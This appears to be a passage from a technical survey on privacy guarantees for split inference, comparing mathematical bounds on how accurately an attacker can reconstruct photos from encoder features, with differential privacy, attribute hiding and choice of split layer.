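An alternative to estimating entropy is to measure how strongly the features respond to changes in the photo. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, did this for encoders that add Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. The *Fisher information* is

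$$I(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}J(x)^\top J(x)$$

It is large in directions where a small change to the photo moves the features by much more than the noise does.

A classical result, the Cramér–Rao bound, turns Fisher information into a minimum error, but only for unbiased attacks, whose reconstructions are correct on average for each photo. Real inverters are biased towards typical photos. An attacker who always submits the mean image ignores the features entirely, and the Cramér–Rao bound does not apply to it. Maeng and colleagues therefore used the van Trees inequality, which also accounts for what the attacker knows beforehand:

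$$\xi\;\ge\;\frac{d}{\operatorname{Tr}\mathbb{E}[I(x)]+\operatorname{Tr}S}$$

The matrix $S$ measures how tightly the distribution of photos constrains each direction before the attacker sees any features. For $n$ alone, the Fisher information is $b^2/v$ and $S=1$, so the bound is $v/(b^2+v)$, which is again exact. If the phone sends the same input five times with fresh noise each time, the Fisher information is five times as large, and with $b^2=v$ the minimum error falls from 0.5 to 0.167.

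Because the traces add all directions together, one direction with little noise can dominate the sum. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, instead invert the whole matrix and then take the trace:

$$\xi\;\ge\;\frac1d\operatorname{Tr}\Big(\big(\mathbb{E}[I(x)]+S\big)^{-1}\Big)$$

The table compares the bounds for the two-number example when the best possible error is 0.0001 on $s$ and 0.5 on $n$.

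| Quantity | Average error per number |
|---|---|
| True minimum | 0.25 |
| Bound of Hwang and colleagues | 0.25 |
| Bound of Xia and colleagues | 0.007 |
| Bound of Maeng and colleagues | 0.0002 |

Hwang and colleagues also give a bound for encoders without noise. It counts only directions that the encoder ignores for every photo, called the *null space*. If the columns of $U$ span those directions, then

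$$\xi\;\ge\;\frac1d\operatorname{Tr}\big((U^\top S\,U)^{-1}\big)$$

In the noiseless example, the bound is 0.5 per number when $b=0$. This is correct because the attacker recovers $s$ exactly and gets no information about $n$. At $b=0.001$, the null space is empty and the bound is zero, which is also correct because $n$ is still recoverable.

An encoder with fewer features than pixels must lose some directions for each photo, but a deep network may lose different directions for different photos. If no single direction is lost for all photos, the noiseless bound is zero, so the bound favours encoders that always discard the same kind of detail.

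In practice, estimated derivatives are rarely exactly zero, so Hwang and colleagues count a direction as ignored if its squared strength is below one ten-thousandth of the strongest direction's. This makes the bound more informative but breaks the guarantee. In the noiseless example with $b=0.009$, the rule would treat $n$ as erased and give a minimum error of 0.5, although an attacker could recover $n$ exactly. None of the tested attacks violated the bounds at this threshold, but some did when the threshold was one hundredth. Stronger attacks might also violate the bounds at the lower threshold, a possibility that a guaranteed bound would rule out.

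### What the derivative bounds assume

Both derivative bounds need a differentiable encoder and a smooth distribution of photos. To make the encoder differentiable, the researchers replaced common components such as ReLU with smooth equivalents. To smooth the distribution, Hwang and colleagues followed the earlier work and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every photo before encoding it. On a 0–1 pixel scale, an attacker who recovered the clean photo perfectly would have a mean squared error of 0.01 against the noisy one, so a bound of 0.01 or less does not rule out full recovery of the clean photo.

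The matrix $S$ must also be estimated, and an estimate that is too small makes the bound too high. Maeng and colleagues warn that their bound should be used as a guideline when the estimate is inexact. Hwang and colleagues obtained a better estimate from a public diffusion model, but that estimate still failed their consistency check in some directions.

The tests covered encoders with random weights and encoders trained for the task, but none trained against an inverter. The MSE bounds held in all the reported tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They were fairly tight for linear encoders and early splits, and loose for deeper trained encoders. The gap at deeper layers could mean that the bounds understate the protection, or that the attacks were too weak.

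Hwang and colleagues extended the bounds to the perceptual distance LPIPS, but the results were even looser. For practical use, they suggest comparing the MSE bound with its ceiling, the value it would have if the features carried no information. On CIFAR-10, the tested reconstructions became largely uninformative only when the bound was within about 1% of that ceiling. Some handwritten digits were still recognisable when the bound was within 0.5% of it.

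### Comparison with differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a promise that an observer can barely tell two inputs apart. Applied to an encoder, its simplest form requires that for any two photos $x$ and $x'$ and any set of features $A$,

$$\Pr[z\in A\mid x]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[z\in A\mid x']$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee. The condition covers every pair of photos, including pairs of one smiling and one unsmiling face, which the task head must distinguish. If half of the people are smiling, no task head can be right more than $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$ of the time. This limit is 73% at $\varepsilon=1$, and 90% accuracy requires $\varepsilon$ of at least 2.2. Hwang and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Carlini and colleagues that an encoding can't combine strong indistinguishability with usefulness.

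Reconstruction bounds allow the features to reveal the smile as long as the whole photo remains hard to recover. They express reconstruction error in familiar units, but their guarantee is weaker than that of differential privacy. Maeng and colleagues point out that the bound has to be an average over photos, because an attacker who always guesses the same photo will be exactly right whenever that photo is the target. The bound therefore does not guarantee protection for any particular person. Unlike differential privacy, it also depends on the distribution of photos, and it does not prevent an attacker from inferring a private attribute.

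Developers more often use differential privacy to protect the people whose records trained a model. They limit each record's influence on the weights and add noise during training. This does not protect the features that users send to the finished model.

Even for training records, $\varepsilon$ does not directly show how accurately someone could reconstruct one. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, derive a limit on that accuracy for an attacker who sees every training update and knows all the other records. Their bound has the same form as that of Xia and colleagues, but it replaces the conditional entropy with the record's entropy minus the information leaked by training.

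Bourne and Allison found that this form can be weak for high-dimensional images, so they rotate the image's coordinates and divide them into small blocks of equal variance. The rotation spreads tightly constrained directions over all the blocks. But the bound for each block must be calculated as if the full leak concerned that block alone, so the method works best when the total leak is small. Features that support a detailed description of a face probably leak too much for small blocks to help.

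They also avoid a technical problem with applying continuous entropy to photos, whose pixels take a limited number of values. Their proof adds a little imaginary noise to the target, then subtracts its contribution to the error. On four image datasets, including CelebA, their limits remained above zero even for $\varepsilon$ greater than 10, which is usually considered weak privacy.

### What the label gives away

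A perfectly accurate classifier limits privacy, because the attacker can always use its answer. In the two-number example, the label is the sign of $s$, so the least revealing encoder that keeps full accuracy sends only that sign. The attacker then guesses the average of $s$ for that sign, which is $\pm\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $\pm0.80$. The remaining variance of $s$ is $1-2/\pi=0.363$, and the variance of $n$ is 1. No encoder with full accuracy can therefore raise the best attacker's total error above 1.363, compared with 2 for an attacker who receives nothing.

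Raising the error further lowers accuracy. For example, if the encoder outputs the wrong sign 10% of the time at random, the remaining variance of $s$ rises to 0.593 and the total to 1.593, but the classifier is right only 90% of the time.

For photos, the corresponding attack submits the average image of the predicted class. When Hwang and colleagues tried this with handwritten digits, the average 7, 1 or 0 looked much like the original, even though the label carries only 3.3 bits. But the average cat in CIFAR-10 did not resemble any particular cat. They conclude that if a paper reports both high accuracy on digits and reconstructions worse than these averages, its attack was probably weak. The undefended smile encoder of Xiao and colleagues came close to this limit.

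Some privacy can be gained without losing accuracy. *FedPix* (2026) analyses a linear model in which the label depends on only some directions of the input. An encoder can remove all the other directions without losing any information about the label, but removing directions the label depends on makes even the best possible classifier less accurate. In the two-number example, erasing $n$ loses no information about the label. Private information in real photos can rarely be separated this way, because the pixels around the mouth that show a smile also help to identify the person.

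### When a private attribute is linked to the label

The cost is easier to calculate when the encoder has to hide one attribute. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, consider a yes-or-no label $Y$ and a yes-or-no private attribute $A$. They define the adversary's advantage, $\mathrm{Adv}$, as the largest possible gap between how often it answers "yes" for people with the attribute and for people without it. If $\mathrm{Err}_0$ and $\mathrm{Err}_1$ are the classifier's error rates in the two groups, then

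$$\mathrm{Err}_0+\mathrm{Err}_1\;\ge\;\frac12\Big(\sqrt{D}-\sqrt{\mathrm{Adv}}\Big)^2\qquad\text{when }\mathrm{Adv}\le D$$

Here $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label's distributions in the two groups. It is 0 if the label is equally common in both and 1 if the attribute determines the label.

Suppose that 60% of the women and 40% of the men in a collection are smiling. Then $D$ is 0.029, and the theorem implies that if an encoder hides gender completely, the classifier's error rates for women and men must add up to at least 0.015. The theorem correctly shows that some error is unavoidable, but it greatly understates how much in this case. If the features reveal nothing about gender, the classifier must answer "smiling" equally often for women and men. Since the true rates differ by 20 percentage points, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.20, an average of at least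 10%.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the adversary's error. If $H$ is the conditional entropy of the attribute given the features, in bits, then any adversary that uses only the features is wrong at least $H/(2\log_2(6/H))$ of the time. When $H=1$, the features reveal nothing about an evenly split attribute and the true minimum error is 50%, but the bound is only 19%.

To apply this bound to real encoders, they estimated $H$ with the loss of the best adversary their algorithm had found. That loss can never be lower than the true conditional entropy, so whenever a better adversary exists, the estimate is too high, and so is the guarantee calculated from it. Although the theorem covers every adversary, the guarantee calculated for a particular encoder therefore depends on the strength of the adversary used to estimate $H$.

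In experiments on census records and face photos, adversarial training gave a better balance between accuracy and hiding attributes than the two differentially private methods tested. These results concern hiding chosen attributes, but hiding a whole photo always conflicts with the task to some extent, because the label is part of what the photo shows.

### Theory of the split point

The data-processing inequality also applies from one layer to the next, so $H(x\mid z)$ can't fall with depth. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines where in an undefended network it rises enough to hinder reconstruction of the input.

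They assume that the encoder is deterministic and that the photos and features have finite precision. Then $H(x\mid z)=H(x)-H(z)$, and an upper limit on the entropy of the features gives a lower limit on the uncertainty about the photo. For $K$ classes and $D$ features, they use

$$H(z)\;\le\;\ln K+\max_c\frac D2\ln\!\left(2\pi e\,\frac{R_c^2}{D}\right)+\text{a correction for precision}$$

$R_c^2$ is the average squared distance between the features of photos in class $c$ and the mean for that class. In early layers, two photos of cats have quite different features. At some later layer, the features of photos in the same class start to become more similar, $R_c^2$ falls, and the limit on $H(x\mid z)$ rises. A developer can measure $R_c^2$ at every layer without training an inverter.

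But $R_c^2$ also falls when a layer shrinks its features without removing information. If a network divides every feature by ten, $R_c^2$ falls to a hundredth of its value. Phones usually use floating-point numbers, whose rounding error shrinks along with the number, so the smaller features keep almost all their information about the input. A sharp fall in $R_c^2$ can help the developer choose which layer to test, but the developer still has to try reconstructing the inputs from that layer's features.

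Liu and colleagues measured reconstruction error at different depths in several networks. In VGG19 on CIFAR-10, the error rose from 0.066 at depth 30 to 0.137 at depth 39, although both layers output the same number of features. The PSNR values suggest that these errors are summed over the three colour channels. If so, guessing the mean colour would give an error of about 0.19, and the inverter's error at depth 39 was about 72% of that.

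Depth alone did not protect the photos from reconstruction. In a 152-layer residual network, the reconstruction error stayed below 0.02 up to block 48, then rose sharply at block 49. Residual networks have shortcuts between layers that let detail pass through many blocks almost unchanged. A six-layer vision transformer carries a separate set of features for each image patch through every layer, and even the final layer's features were enough to reconstruct the photos accurately.

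The team also strengthened the inverter and gave it richer features. On the residual network, this lowered the error by about a third at block 40 but by only 14% at block 50, so the later features resisted these improvements better. But if the split is late enough to reach the more resistant layers, a phone would have to hold over 78% of a ResNet-style network's parameters, compared with 2.5% for VGG19.
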